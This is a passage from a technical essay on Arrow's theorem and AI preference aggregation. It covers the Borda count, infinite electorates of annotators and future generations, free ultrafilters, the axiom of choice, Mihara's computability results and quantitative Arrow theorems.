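All these methods are consistent with Arrow's theorem because each fails at least one of its conditions. The standard method violates independence and, with a restricted reward model, sometimes unanimity as well. Nash learning and the proportional method do not produce the ranking the theorem requires. In a finite population, any method that avoids a dictator must fail at least one of the theorem's other conditions. A fixed ranking that ignores the voters also lies outside the theorem, so lying outside it is no evidence that a method is good.

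The best defence of the standard method is that independence is not worth keeping. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, calls the condition "unjustifiably stringent". Maskin accepts that it prevents a minor candidate from spoiling an election by splitting the vote, but argues that a weaker condition can do that too, and that Arrow's version makes a rule insensitive to how strongly people feel. The weaker condition, which Gendler (2024) also examines in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, lets the ranking of x and y depend on how many alternatives each voter puts between them. Maskin shows that only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several others. On this account, the reversal in the 60–40 example is reasonable, because the people who switched from b, c, a to b, a, c no longer put anything between b and a, which suggests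 that their preference for b over a has weakened.

Maskin's result relies on a continuum of voters, as Barokas and Nitzan (2025) observe in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*. They extend it to finite populations by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much. The continuum in Maskin's result supports a rule that counts everyone, whereas an infinite electorate in Fishburn's theorem allows a rule that can ignore almost everyone.

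Maskin's defence is less convincing for AI than for elections. The number of responses between b and a indicates strength of feeling only if the pool covers the possible answers fairly evenly. In AI training, a language model usually writes the responses, and developers decide which to include. If c is a paraphrase of b, people who rank b, c, a may barely care whether they get b or a. They put c between the two only because it was in the pool.

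Even preferences as orderly as a weighted sum of features can cause Arrow's problem once there are at least two features. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses and a single feature, where a weighted sum can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Those two rankings are opposites, so majority voting never produces a cycle if voters hold only those two. With two or more features, Hollender and Kraiczy note that if three responses don't lie on a line, suitable weights can produce any scores for them, up to a constant. All six rankings are then possible, and three alternatives are enough for Arrow's theorem.

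The failures may still be rare. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees for every possible case can rule out methods that work well on realistic data, and that such guarantees can also be too optimistic, because a method may fail badly when its users or data change. The proofs about duplicates and unanimity show that failures can happen, and the experiments with colours and descriptions of Paris use simulated preferences, so neither shows how often deployed reward models fail.

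Violating independence changes who has power. Under an Arrow-consistent rule, a decisive coalition that prefers x to y gets x ranked above y, whatever other responses are in the pool. Under the Borda count, the people who assemble the pool can reverse a 60–40 majority by adding one paraphrase. They may do so by accident. Their influence is limited, because an unrestricted reward model never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it. Unlike an invisible dictator, they are real people whom an auditor can name, and the auditor can test their influence by removing the duplicates and refitting the scores.

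## Can the voters in value learning be infinitely many?

A rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions can avoid having a dictator only if there are infinitely many voters. Whether this helps an AI developer depends on whom the system counts as a voter, which can be defined in several ways.

### People now alive

About eight billion people are alive today, which is a finite number, so Arrow's original theorem applies and any Arrow-consistent rule for them has a dictator. Adding everyone who has ever lived would still leave the electorate finite. We also can't exclude awkward profiles on the grounds that nobody could describe the coalitions involved, because a computer can store any coalition of living people as eight billion yes-or-no entries, which take up about one gigabyte.

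### Annotators drawn from a distribution

Halpern and colleagues model an annotator as a random draw from a target population, so the share P(y ≻ z) is the probability that the annotator prefers y to z. The formula is the same for eight billion people with equal chances of selection and for a smooth distribution over infinitely many possible annotators, but the smooth distribution is often easier to work with. Economists use infinite societies for the same reason, despite what Eastaugh calls their "prima facie implausibility".

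Suppose each possible annotator corresponds to a number between 0 and 1, which measures how much they care about brevity. We can recognise coalitions such as everyone above 0.7, or everyone at exactly 0.25. Because this electorate is infinite, some rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. But real people occupy at most eight billion of the points. The decisive coalitions under such a rule form a free ultrafilter, which contains no finite coalition, so the points that nobody occupies could together overrule every real person. An infinite electorate can help us calculate with a finite one, but it would be a mistake to let it choose the AI's objective.

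We could instead get infinitely many voters by counting each draw of an annotator as a voter and imagining that the draws never end. Collecting more comparisons this way adds ballots, but they still come from the same finite set of people. If there are 1,000 annotators, we can sort the draws into 1,000 groups, one for each annotator, and by the partition lemma exactly one of these groups is decisive. If that annotator always gives the same ranking, the collective ranking adopts all of that annotator's strict preferences.

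### A new medicine and infinitely many possible states

The infinite electorate that social choice theorists have worked out most carefully also contains only finitely many people. In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, Mihara (1997) imagines a regulator choosing a policy for a new medicine, such as "prescription only" or "experimental use only on nonhumans". The regulator consults a panel of experts, who are reluctant to give definite answers because much about the medicine will still be unknown when the regulator has to decide. The regulator therefore specifies possible states of the world and asks the experts to rank the policies in each one. A state might specify how much good the next dozen years of research would do if the regulator allowed only experiments, and how many people the medicine would kill over the next decade under an unrestrictive policy.

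If we can number the possible states 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, we can also number the person-state pairs, which are Mihara's voters. A coalition is recognisable if an algorithm can determine whether any given pair belongs to it.

Mihara argues that this way of obtaining an infinite society is natural and has some advantages. The experts never have to compare one policy in one state with another policy in a different state, just as Arrow's framework never requires comparing one person's gains with another's losses. They also don't have to estimate how likely each state is. Although there are infinitely many states, no expert has to answer infinitely many questions, because the rule covers only profiles in which each expert can finitely describe the states where they prefer x to y, for example "whenever the medicine would cause fewer than 500 deaths". *The non-democratic side of regular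 sets* (2020) supports Mihara's interpretation, but also discusses criticisms of infinite populations in economic models.

### The person behind the decisive voters

Suppose there are three experts. We can number the voters so that expert 1 accounts for voters 0, 3, 6, ..., expert 2 for voters 1, 4, 7, ... and expert 3 for voters 2, 5, 8, .... An algorithm can easily recognise these three coalitions, and exactly one of them is decisive. Say it is expert 2's, and suppose the experts' favourite policies are as follows:

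| Expert | Favourite in even-numbered states | Favourite in odd-numbered states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prescription only | Prescription only |
| 2 | Experiments only | Unrestricted sale |
| 3 | Prescription only | Prescription only |

Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered states of expert 2 are decisive, so the group's first choice is experiments only or unrestricted sale. It can't be prescription only, even though two of the three experts prefer that policy in every state.

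The same is true of any profile without ties. The group prefers x to y exactly when the states in which expert 2 prefers x to y form a set that the ultrafilter selects. The answers of experts 1 and 3 make no difference. If the ultrafilter is free, no single person-state pair is a dictator, but expert 2 is still a dictator among the people.

The argument assumes that the coalition algebra contains, for each expert, the set of all pairs that belong to that expert. An algebra could leave these sets out, but the rule would then have no answer when one expert prefers x in every state and the other two prefer y in every state, and this disagreement is too ordinary to exclude.

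Mihara addressed this problem in the 2001 paper on strategic voting. Its result concerns rules that pick a single winner, but it relies on the same property of ultrafilters. If each person's preferences are the same in every state, perhaps because people know too little to tell the states apart, only one person's preferences count. If each person can distinguish only finitely many events, then one person and one event determine the outcome. In the medicine example, the policy might depend entirely on what expert 2 would want if the medicine caused fewer than 500 deaths. Mihara concludes that this can be avoided only if at least one person has "infinite cognitive power", meaning the ability to distinguish infinitely many states.

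That person would have to be the decisive one, since nobody else's powers of discrimination affect the result. Even unlimited powers would only prevent a single event from settling everything, and the other experts would still have no influence on the result.

The electorate is infinite here partly because Mihara counts each person-state pair as a voter. We could instead keep the three experts as the voters and treat each policy in each state as a separate alternative. They would then have to rank "prescription only in state 5" against "unrestricted sale in state 9". Mihara points out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to this version, and so does Arrow's theorem, because there are only three voters. Mihara prefers person-state pairs because society doesn't choose which state occurs, so comparisons between states are often meaningless, which is a good reason not to ask for them.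 But both versions describe the same experts facing the same uncertainty, and in both one expert is a dictator.

A regulator who could wait until the state was known could divide power more than one who had to settle on a single ranking beforehand. Arrow's theorem would then apply to each state separately, so each state would have a dictator, possibly a different one each time. Expert 1 might decide if the medicine was dangerous, and expert 3 if it was safe. Reward models are closer to this case, because annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time. An Arrow-consistent rule for responses could therefore have a different dictator for each prompt.

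Mihara also allows a voter to be a person at a certain date. If we divide each life into infinitely many moments, the electorate is infinite even without uncertainty, but exactly one person's moments are decisive.

### Future generations without end

Future people are a better candidate, because an endless series of generations would contain infinitely many separate people. Mihara gives the example of a national government choosing between policies that affect future generations. In the example, each person has a number that encodes facts about them, such as their sex and their economic or social class. An algorithm can then use that number alone to check whether the person belongs to a coalition like "all women".

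If each generation is finite, only finitely many people will be born before any future date, however distant. A rule without a dictator has the cofinite coalitions property, so whenever everyone born after that date agrees, they can overrule everyone born before it, including the present generation.

Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes that neither the present nor the future should be allowed to dictate long-term decisions, and shows that some ways of evaluating welfare over time meet both requirements. If we set aside ties, Arrow-consistent rules can't meet both. With a free ultrafilter, the distant future always prevails, and with a principal one, the dictator lives at some particular time and nobody born later has any influence.

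Nobody can ask future people what they want. Mihara accepts that their preferences would be imagined, and argues that it is reasonable to require "what is imagined" to "be describable". The rule would then have to handle a forecast that people will prefer x until the year 2500 and y afterwards, but not an endless list of preferences with no pattern. Given that forecast, a rule based on a free ultrafilter would select y.

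In the 2001 paper, Mihara adds that in practice the preferences would come from a finite number of living voters representing future generations. This brings back the problem with the experts. Suppose 1,000 living people each report the preferences of a different group of future people. By the partition lemma, exactly one of them represents a decisive group. That person might conscientiously try to report what the group will want, but would be a dictator if they reported their own ranking for the whole group.

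### A condition that favours the first generation

When voters are generations, a further condition becomes natural, and it shifts power from the distant future to the present. *Multi-Profile Intertemporal Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2012) surveys research in which each generation is one voter and the alternatives are endless plans that specify an outcome for every period. In 1978 Ferejohn and Page introduced a condition called stationarity, which says that if two plans have the same outcome in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest one period earlier must not change how society ranks them. They proved that if an Arrow-consistent rule satisfies stationarity, generation 1 is a dictator.

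The proof needs only four plans. Let G be a good outcome and B a bad one, and suppose each generation cares only about its own period:

| Plan | Periods 1 to 6, with the last two repeating for ever |
|---|---|
| P | G B G B G B |
| Q | B G B G B G |
| R | G G B G B G |
| S | B B G B G B |

P is G followed by Q, and Q is B followed by P. R is G followed by P, and S is B followed by Q.

Either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered generations are decisive. Suppose it is the even-numbered ones. They prefer Q to P, so society does too. By stationarity, society's preference stays the same if we put G in front of both plans, so society prefers P to R. It also stays the same if we put B in front of both instead, so society prefers S to Q. Society's ranking, from best to worst, is therefore S, Q, P, R. But all the even-numbered generations prefer R to S, so society must too, which is a contradiction.

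The odd-numbered generations must therefore be decisive. Society prefers P to Q, and the same two steps now give the ranking R, P, Q, S. Generations 3, 5, 7 and so on prefer S to R, but society ranks R above S, so they are not decisive. Their complement, generation 1 and all the even-numbered generations, must therefore be decisive. Generation 1 is the only generation in both this coalition and the odd-numbered one. Since the intersection of two decisive coalitions is decisive, generation 1 is a dictator. If we count people instead of generations as the voters, the first generation is a finite decisive coalition, and one of its members is a dictator.

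Packel showed in 1980 that if generations can have any preferences over whole plans, no rule satisfies both unanimity and stationarity, not even a dictatorship. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, consider stationarity too demanding, because it still takes the first generation's preferences into account after removing that generation's period. Their version removes that generation's ranking along with its period. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own outcome, and that society is indifferent between two plans if every generation is. The only Arrow-consistent rule left is a dictatorship in which generation 1 decides, generation 2 breaks any ties, generation 3 breaks those that remain, and so on.

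A defender of the infinite electorate would have to reject both versions of stationarity, because a free ultrafilter satisfies neither. But without stationarity, Arrow's conditions allow the rule to neglect everyone alive today.

### Infinitely many people beyond our reach

According to *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, widely accepted cosmological theories imply that spacetime is probably infinite, and that its population probably is too. An AI system on Earth might still affect only finitely many of these people. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many plausible methods of evaluating outcomes in an infinite universe let us reason as if the part we can affect were all that existed. They also describe improbable scenarios in which our actions would have infinite predictable effects, and consider these a serious unsolved problem.

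We can't ignore the rest of the universe so easily under ultrafilter rules. Suppose everyone beyond our reach is indifferent between our options. Under a free ultrafilter, these indifferent people form a decisive coalition, so all our options are tied, whatever the affected people want.

One sensible way to break the ties is to require the group to prefer x to y whenever some people prefer x and everyone else is indifferent. Then, on the profiles where everyone beyond our reach is indifferent among all the options, the rule satisfies Arrow's conditions for the finitely many people affected, so one of them is a dictator. This follows from Arrow's original theorem and is not a published result about AI. Including distant strangers in the electorate therefore doesn't remove the dictator from decisions that concern only us.

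### Idealised and copied people

Some proposals for AI systems, such as coherent extrapolated volition, rely on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. We could define infinitely many versions of each person, one after a year of reflection, one after two years, and so on. A computer could also simulate copies of people, although a real computer could run only finitely many in any finite time.

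If every version derives from one of finitely many people, we can sort the versions by person, and exactly one person's versions are decisive. Versions that have reflected for less than a given time have no effect on the result under a free ultrafilter, because there are only finitely many of them. If the decisive person's views eventually settle, the group adopts the settled view. If that person never stops switching between two opinions, the choice of ultrafilter determines which one the group adopts.

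The argument is different if the versions result from people thinking together. With three people, we can sort the versions by who contributed to them, which gives seven possible sets of contributors, from each person alone to all three together. The versions from exactly one of these sets form a decisive group. If all three people contributed to every version, no single person is a dictator. But in that case their discussions have already largely combined their values, and we can't use Arrow's conditions to judge whether those discussions were fair.

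We could also stipulate an electorate that isn't derived from actual people, such as every mind that a finite computer program could describe. This electorate would be infinite, and we couldn't group its members by finitely many originals. But all the people who have ever lived would be a finite coalition within it, and under a free ultrafilter, minds that exist only as descriptions could overrule them.

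The infinite theorem therefore avoids a dictator among people only if the voters cannot be traced back to finitely many individuals. Endless future generations with preferences of their own meet this condition, but no developer can collect their rankings. A developer could train a model on many living people's judgments and use it to predict what future generations will want. If each prediction drew on everyone's judgments, none of those people need be a dictator. But the model would then have to combine conflicting judgments to produce the rankings that the Arrow-consistent rule needs, so the original problem of combining human values would arise in training the model.

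## Could a computer carry out such a rule?

With infinitely many voters, such as an endless series of generations, anyone who wants an Arrow-consistent rule without a dictator still has to be able to apply it. Critics often call such rules "non-constructive", a word that covers two different problems. If every set of voters counts as a coalition, nobody can fully specify such a rule. If only some sets count, it may be possible to define one precisely, but a computer may still be unable to follow it.

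### What the axiom of choice adds

Most mathematicians work with the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF) together with the axiom of choice. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026) explains the axiom of choice as the claim that, given any set of nonempty boxes, there is a way to choose exactly one element from each. If the boxes contain whole numbers, we don't need the axiom, because we can take the smallest number in each box. The axiom matters when there are infinitely many boxes and no such method for choosing.

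The construction behind Fishburn's theorem goes through the coalitions, or sets of voters, one at a time. Even if the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, there are as many coalitions as points on a line, so no ordinary list includes them all. The axiom of choice guarantees that some longer kind of ordering does, but it doesn't provide one. Each step of the construction is clear, but the result depends on the order of the steps, which is unknown.

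Eastaugh explains that, over ZF, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter. Each can be derived from the other without the axiom of choice, using Kirman and Sondermann's theorem and its converse. The statement about ultrafilters can't be proved in ZF alone, but it follows from the axiom of choice and is weaker than it.

This is also why no explicit example follows. If someone wrote down a definition and proved in ZF that it described a free ultrafilter, ZF would prove that free ultrafilters exist, which is impossible. The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist but doesn't specify which coalitions belong to one. A partial exception is Kurt Gödel's constructible universe, a collection of sets built up in stages from the empty set. Its sets have a definite order, which gives a definite free ultrafilter. But the usual axioms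 don't imply that every set belongs to this universe, and Fatalini and Serafin report that some set theorists believe that not every set does.

A weaker axiom, dependent choice, allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. Fatalini and Serafin note that it is enough for most of mathematical analysis and that mathematicians generally accept it. But it isn't enough to prove Fishburn's theorem. Robert Solovay constructed a model of ZF and dependent choice, meaning a structure that satisfies those axioms, in which every Arrow-consistent rule for voters 0, 1, 2 and so on has a dictator.

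### Rules that treat finitely many classes of voters alike

Without the axiom of choice, an Arrow-consistent rule with no dictator can be either impossible or easy to define, depending on which coalitions exist. Brunner and Mihara study models of set theory in which the axiom fails. In some of them, an infinite electorate has only dictatorial Arrow-consistent rules. In others, the electorate is "amorphous", which means that it is infinite but cannot be split into two infinite coalitions, as the whole numbers can be split into even and odd. Such splits are the hard cases for a rule without a dictator. Because they never arise here, the coalitions that leave out only finitely many voters form a free ultrafilter, which gives a simple rule with no dictator.

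Brunner and Mihara use these models to study which rules people could describe. They consider rules that divide the voters into finitely many classes and give the same result whenever voters in the same class exchange ballots. If every set of voters is a coalition, an Arrow-consistent rule of this kind must have a dictator. By the partition lemma, exactly one class is decisive. If that class had two or more members, exchanging ballots within it could reverse the group's preference, as the exchange between neighbours did. The class therefore contains only one voter, who is the dictator.

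They regard rules that fail this test as "empirically meaningless", which seems too harsh. The test rejects the rule in which voter 0 decides, voter 1 breaks any ties, voter 2 breaks those that remain, and so on. That rule is easy to understand, but it treats infinitely many voters differently from one another.

### A game that no one can win

Litak (2018), in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, objects to economists' reliance on the axiom of choice and compares it with the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts it. Under the axiom of determinacy, one player has a winning strategy in every game where two players take turns for ever, each seeing all the earlier moves and choosing from a countable set of possible moves.

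Litak uses a game to show what determinacy implies for Arrow's problem. Suppose an Arrow-consistent rule for voters 0, 1, 2 and so on has no dictator. Two players take turns naming finite sets of voters, possibly empty, and may not name anyone twice. The first player wins if the voters she names over the whole game form a decisive coalition.

Suppose the first player had a winning strategy. The second player could ignore her opening move and use the same strategy against her later moves, leaving out any voters she named at the start. She named only finitely many, so leaving them out does not affect whether his coalition is decisive. His coalition would be decisive, so hers, which shares no members with it, would not be, and her strategy would fail.

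Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. He could add the lowest-numbered voter still available whenever necessary, so that every voter is eventually named. Since he wins, the first player's coalition isn't decisive, so its complement, the second player's coalition, must be. But the first player could open with the empty set and then use the same strategy to make her own coalition decisive, which contradicts the assumption that the second player's strategy wins. If such a rule exists, then, neither player has a winning strategy and determinacy fails, so under determinacy every Arrow-consistent rule for a countable electorate has a dictator.

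Litak proposes that economists rely only on principles that are consistent with the axiom of choice and also with the axiom of determinacy, as dependent choice is. This excludes Fishburn's theorem for countable electorates, which contradicts determinacy. Litak isn't asking economists to replace choice with determinacy, and accepts that determinacy is no more constructive.

Fatalini and Serafin agree that economists should use as little choice as possible, but they show that the determinacy test can give odd results. Choice and determinacy both imply that there is a free ultrafilter on the smallest uncountable set that can be well ordered. The test therefore permits a free ultrafilter on that set but not on the whole numbers, and it is hard to see why economists should accept one and reject the other. Fatalini and Serafin prefer to compare how much choice different objects need. They prove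 that Arrow-consistent rules without a dictator for a countable electorate need strictly more choice than some equitable orderings of infinite streams of welfare. *The non-democratic side of regular sets* shares Litak's scepticism about unrestricted choice but also rejects determinacy as the way to decide which uses of infinite populations are legitimate.

### Mihara's theorem and the halting problem

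A designer can avoid the axiom of choice by recognising fewer coalitions. In the 1997 paper that contains the medicine example, Mihara numbers the voters and recognises a coalition only if a program can decide, from any voter's number, whether that voter belongs to it.

To compare x and y, the rule receives three such programs: one for the voters who prefer x, one for those who prefer y and one for those who are indifferent. Mihara calls a rule pairwise computable if, for each pair of alternatives, some algorithm can always determine from these programs whether the group prefers x to y. Mihara proves that every pairwise computable Arrow-consistent rule on this electorate has a dictator.

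An example shows why. Take any computer program, and let voter v prefer x to y if the program is still running at step v, and y to x otherwise. We can find any voter's preference by running the program for v steps, so the rule must be able to handle this profile. Suppose the rule has no dictator:

| What the program does | Who prefers x | Who prefers y | Group's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs for ever | Everyone | Nobody | x |
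| Halts at step 1,000,000 | Voters 0 to 999,999 | Everyone else | y |

In the first case the group prefers x because every voter does. In the second it prefers y, because a rule without a dictator follows any preference that all but finitely many voters share. This holds however late the program halts. The group therefore prefers x exactly when the program never halts, so an algorithm for the rule could determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program.

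Such an algorithm could settle open problems in mathematics, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program could check these numbers in order and halt at the first one that is not. The group would prefer x exactly if the program never halts, which is to say if the conjecture is true.

A dictatorship avoids the problem because it needs only one voter's preference. If voter 50 is the dictator, a computer can run the program for 50 steps and stop. But a rule with a dictator isn't always computable. In Mihara's example, voter 0 is the dictator and a free ultrafilter breaks voter 0's ties. If voter 0 is indifferent and everyone else votes as in the halting example, computing the result again requires determining whether the program halts.

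Mihara's definition of computability is fairly weak. It allows a different algorithm for each pair of alternatives, and it lets an algorithm give any answer, or none, if the description is faulty. Requiring the algorithm to detect faulty descriptions would exclude even ordinary dictatorships, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will give an answer for every voter.

Mihara argues that computability matters even for a committee, because an algorithm gives the same result whoever carries it out and leaves officials no room to use their own judgment. On this view, computability is a way of expressing the idea of due process.

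### An explicit rule that no computer can follow

Mihara's theorem doesn't prevent us from defining a rule without a dictator for the same electorate. There are only countably many programs, so we can put all the recognised coalitions in an ordinary list. Mihara did this in the 1999 paper on "more visible" invisible dictators. Go down the list and accept a coalition if infinitely many voters belong both to it and to every coalition accepted so far. Otherwise, reject it. If the list began with the following coalitions, the results would be:

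| Coalition | Voters it shares with all those accepted so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | All even numbers | Accept |
| Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 6 | Accept |
| Odd numbers | None | Reject |
| Powers of 2 | None | Reject |
| Square numbers | Squares of multiples of 6 | Accept |
| Numbers below a million | Finitely many | Reject |

The accepted coalitions form a free ultrafilter, and the group prefers x to y exactly when the voters who prefer x to y form an accepted coalition. Each step of the construction has one correct result, so it doesn't need the axiom of choice.

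The result still depends on the order of the list. If the odd numbers came first, the rule would accept them and reject the even numbers. Mihara's order comes from a numbering of all possible programs, so the arbitrary choice is now of a numbering instead of an ultrafilter. Two engineers who numbered the programs differently could follow the same instructions and get opposite results.

The difficulty for a computer is determining whether coalitions share infinitely many voters. Mihara uses an oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers every question of a certain kind. This one can tell whether the set of numbers that a program accepts is finite. A weaker oracle, for the halting problem, could tell us whether two coalitions share any voter numbered above a million, because we could write a program that searches for one and halts when it finds it. But the overlap is infinite only if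 the answer is yes for every number in place of a million, and the halting oracle can't check all of those at once. To compare x and y with Mihara's oracle, we go down the list until we reach the coalition that prefers x, and the oracle answers only finitely many questions along the way.

This shows that carrying out the rule is no harder than answering the oracle's questions. No algorithm can answer those questions in general, so Mihara warns that the result doesn't make the rule computable in the ordinary sense.

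### Whether a weaker oracle would be enough

Mihara left open whether an oracle for the halting problem is enough to compute some Arrow-consistent rule without a dictator, and Eastaugh still described the question as open in 2024. That oracle is not enough for any such rule. The following argument does not come from a published paper, but it uses only standard facts about computability.

An ordinary program can work out anything that a program with a halting oracle can, if it can revise its answer a finite number of times. It can treat every program that hasn't halted yet as one that never will, and correct the answer if one halts later. The answer will eventually be right and stay right, but we may never know that the latest one is final.

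Suppose an ordinary program could carry out a rule without a dictator by producing a series of provisional results that eventually settles on the group's preference. Let voter v prefer y if provisional result number v is x, and x if it is y. If the results settle on x, then all but finitely many voters prefer y, so the group must prefer y and the program is wrong. The same argument applies if they settle on y. The voters' preferences are defined using the program's results for those same preferences, but the definition isn't circular, because a standard theorem allows a program to use its own code.

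A halting oracle is therefore too weak, although Mihara's oracle may be stronger than necessary. *Maximal towers and ultrafilter bases in computability* (2021) contains a related theorem about sets that can be recognised by primitive recursive programs, in which the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. Together with standard results, it implies that some oracles weaker than Mihara's are enough if the rule has to recognise only coalitions of this kind.

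### How much mathematics the countable case needs

Eastaugh also measures the difficulty using reverse mathematics, in which researchers start from a weak set of axioms, roughly corresponding to computable mathematics, and determine what must be added to prove a given theorem. Arrow's theorem can be proved from the weak axioms alone. Fishburn's theorem for countable societies, where the voters, coalitions and profiles can be listed, is equivalent to an additional axiom called arithmetical comprehension. This axiom says that any property of whole numbers defines a set if it can be stated using arithmetic and phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". One such set consists of the code numbers of all programs that halt.

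To see why the axiom is enough, we list the coalitions and consider every way of accepting or rejecting the first n of them. Each way picks out the voters who belong to all the accepted coalitions and none of the rejected ones. Finitely many ways cover the infinite electorate, so at least one picks out infinitely many voters. Arithmetical comprehension gives us the set of all ways that do so, for every n. We can then find an infinite sequence of decisions that always leaves infinitely many voters, and the coalitions it accepts form a free ultrafilter. The proof in the other direction resembles the halting example. If a rule without a dictator always exists, we can use its results to define the sets that the axiom provides.

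Arithmetical comprehension is far weaker than the axiom of choice. Eastaugh notes that proving the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a basic result in analysis that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, also requires it. An infinite electorate therefore doesn't by itself require the axiom of choice. The axiom is needed when the rule must cover every set of voters, including sets nobody could describe.

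### An exception that a computer can handle

Some countable societies have a computable rule without a dictator. Eastaugh's example recognises only finite coalitions and those that leave out finitely many voters. We can therefore describe each coalition by a finite list of either its members or the voters it leaves out, with a label to show which. The decisive coalitions are exactly those that leave out finitely many voters, so a computer can carry out the rule by reading the label.

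Such a small algebra excludes nearly all disagreements. The rule gives no answer even if only one voter in every million dissents, throughout the infinite line of voters.

Even this computable exception depends on how the coalitions are described. In the halting example, every coalition is also either finite or missing only finitely many voters, but each is described by a program, and no algorithm can always tell from the program which kind it is. Eastaugh uses the same idea to construct a society that has the same coalitions as the computable exception, but in which every rule without a dictator would solve the halting problem.

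We can extend the exception to coalitions that eventually follow a repeating pattern, such as the even numbers. Consider the voters whose numbers are factorials: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. For any pattern that repeats every k voters, these numbers are all multiples of k from some point on, so eventually either all of them belong to the coalition or none do. If the group adopts the preference these voters eventually agree on, the rule satisfies Arrow's conditions and has no dictator. A computer can find the result directly from a description of the pattern.

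The extended rule can settle a dispute between the even-numbered and odd-numbered voters, but it is hard to recommend. Only nine of the first million voters are on the list, and the rule ignores everyone else. In the medicine example, where expert 1 accounts for voters 0, 3, 6 and so on, it would make expert 1 a dictator among the experts, because every number on the list from 6 onwards is a multiple of 3. The rule also cannot settle a dispute in which every second voter on the list disagrees with the rest, because that disagreement doesn't follow a repeating pattern.

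### What this means for AI systems

None of these results limits an AI system that combines the judgments of finitely many people. Mihara points out that if the voters and alternatives are fixed and finite, we can write any rule as a finite table, so a computer can in principle carry it out. The table may be enormous, with 13²⁰ rows (about 19 billion trillion) for 20 voters and three alternatives. But many rules have much shorter descriptions. The Borda count only requires adding up points, and a simple dictatorship only requires looking up one person's ranking.

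Mihara's theorem therefore rules out only proposals that keep Arrow's conditions, avoid a dictator and recognise a wide range of coalitions in an infinite electorate. The sources don't apply it to AI, but it covers any system that runs on an ordinary computer, including a neural network, so it would apply to a more capable model too. The argument about provisional results also rules out a system that keeps revising its answer and always settles on the right one eventually.

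The problem could arise if a developer used a model to predict what endless future generations will want. The model would be a program that takes a generation's number and returns its ranking, the kind of description Mihara's theorem covers. Running it for the first thousand or even billion generations would not show whether a preference lasts forever. If the model simulated one generation after another in a fixed amount of memory, it would eventually repeat itself, and the rule for repeating patterns could then give an answer. But reaching the first repetition might take longer than any real computer could run.

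A developer could instead accept only simple forecasts, such as a single change of preference in the year 2500. A computer can easily apply a rule without a dictator to such forecasts. The remaining objection is that the rule neglects everyone alive today, which is unrelated to computability.

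## What the infinite case shows about large finite electorates and samples

An infinite electorate is at best a model of a very large finite one. For Arrow-consistent rules it is not a good guide, because finite electorates don't behave more like it as they grow. Such a rule has a dictator whether there are three voters or eight billion, and can avoid having one only when the number of voters is infinite.

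A weaker hope is that a rule for a large electorate could have no dictator and break one of Arrow's requirements so rarely that nobody would notice. Suppose such a rule satisfies unanimity and independence but sometimes produces a cycle. With three alternatives and no ties, n voters can submit 6ⁿ profiles, and Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one of them produces a cycle. For 100 voters, that is one profile in about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. If cycles became that rare, Arrow's theorem would hardly matter for large electorates, and the infinite case would describe them well.

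### How often a large electorate must produce a cycle

The answer depends on how people vote. The simplest assumption is that each voter picks one of the six rankings independently and with equal probability. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, recount that Guilbaud studied majority voting under this assumption in 1952. As the number of voters grows, the proportion of profiles without a cycle approaches 91.2 per cent, so about one large election in eleven produces a cycle.

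Kalai (2002) went beyond majority voting in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, giving a formula for the probability that a rule produces a consistent ranking. The result covers rules for three alternatives that satisfy independence and are balanced, meaning that each alternative in a pair is equally likely to win. If such a rule produces a cycle with probability less than ε, it differs from some dictatorship on less than a fraction Kε of profiles, where the constant K doesn't depend on the number of voters.

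Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the requirement of balance. For every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0, the same for any number of voters, such that a rule for three alternatives produces a cycle with probability at least δ if it meets these conditions:

- It satisfies independence.
- For any two alternatives x and y, the group ranks x above y with probability at least ε.
- For every voter, the rule departs from that voter's dictatorship with probability at least ε.

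The second condition is necessary. Suppose a rule ranks C above A unless every voter prefers A to C, ranks C above B unless every voter prefers B to C, and decides between A and B by majority. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. A cycle can occur only if everyone prefers A to C or everyone prefers B to C, which for 100 voters has a probability of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The rule fulfills the weaker hope, but only because it almost always ranks C first, whatever most voters think of C.

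Mossel's proof uses a voter's influence on a pair, meaning the probability that changing their vote on that pair changes the group's verdict. Suppose one voter has a noticeable influence on A against B, and a different voter has a noticeable influence on B against C. Then there is a noticeable chance that, in the same election, each can change the result on their pair. When that happens, some combination of the two voters' rankings produces a cycle, and each combination has a probability of 1/36. If no voter has much influence on two different pairs, Mossel compares the rule with simple threshold votes, where the chance of a cycle doesn't vanish as the electorate grows. If a single voter has a large influence on at least two pairs, either cycles are again fairly common or the rule is close to that voter's dictatorship.

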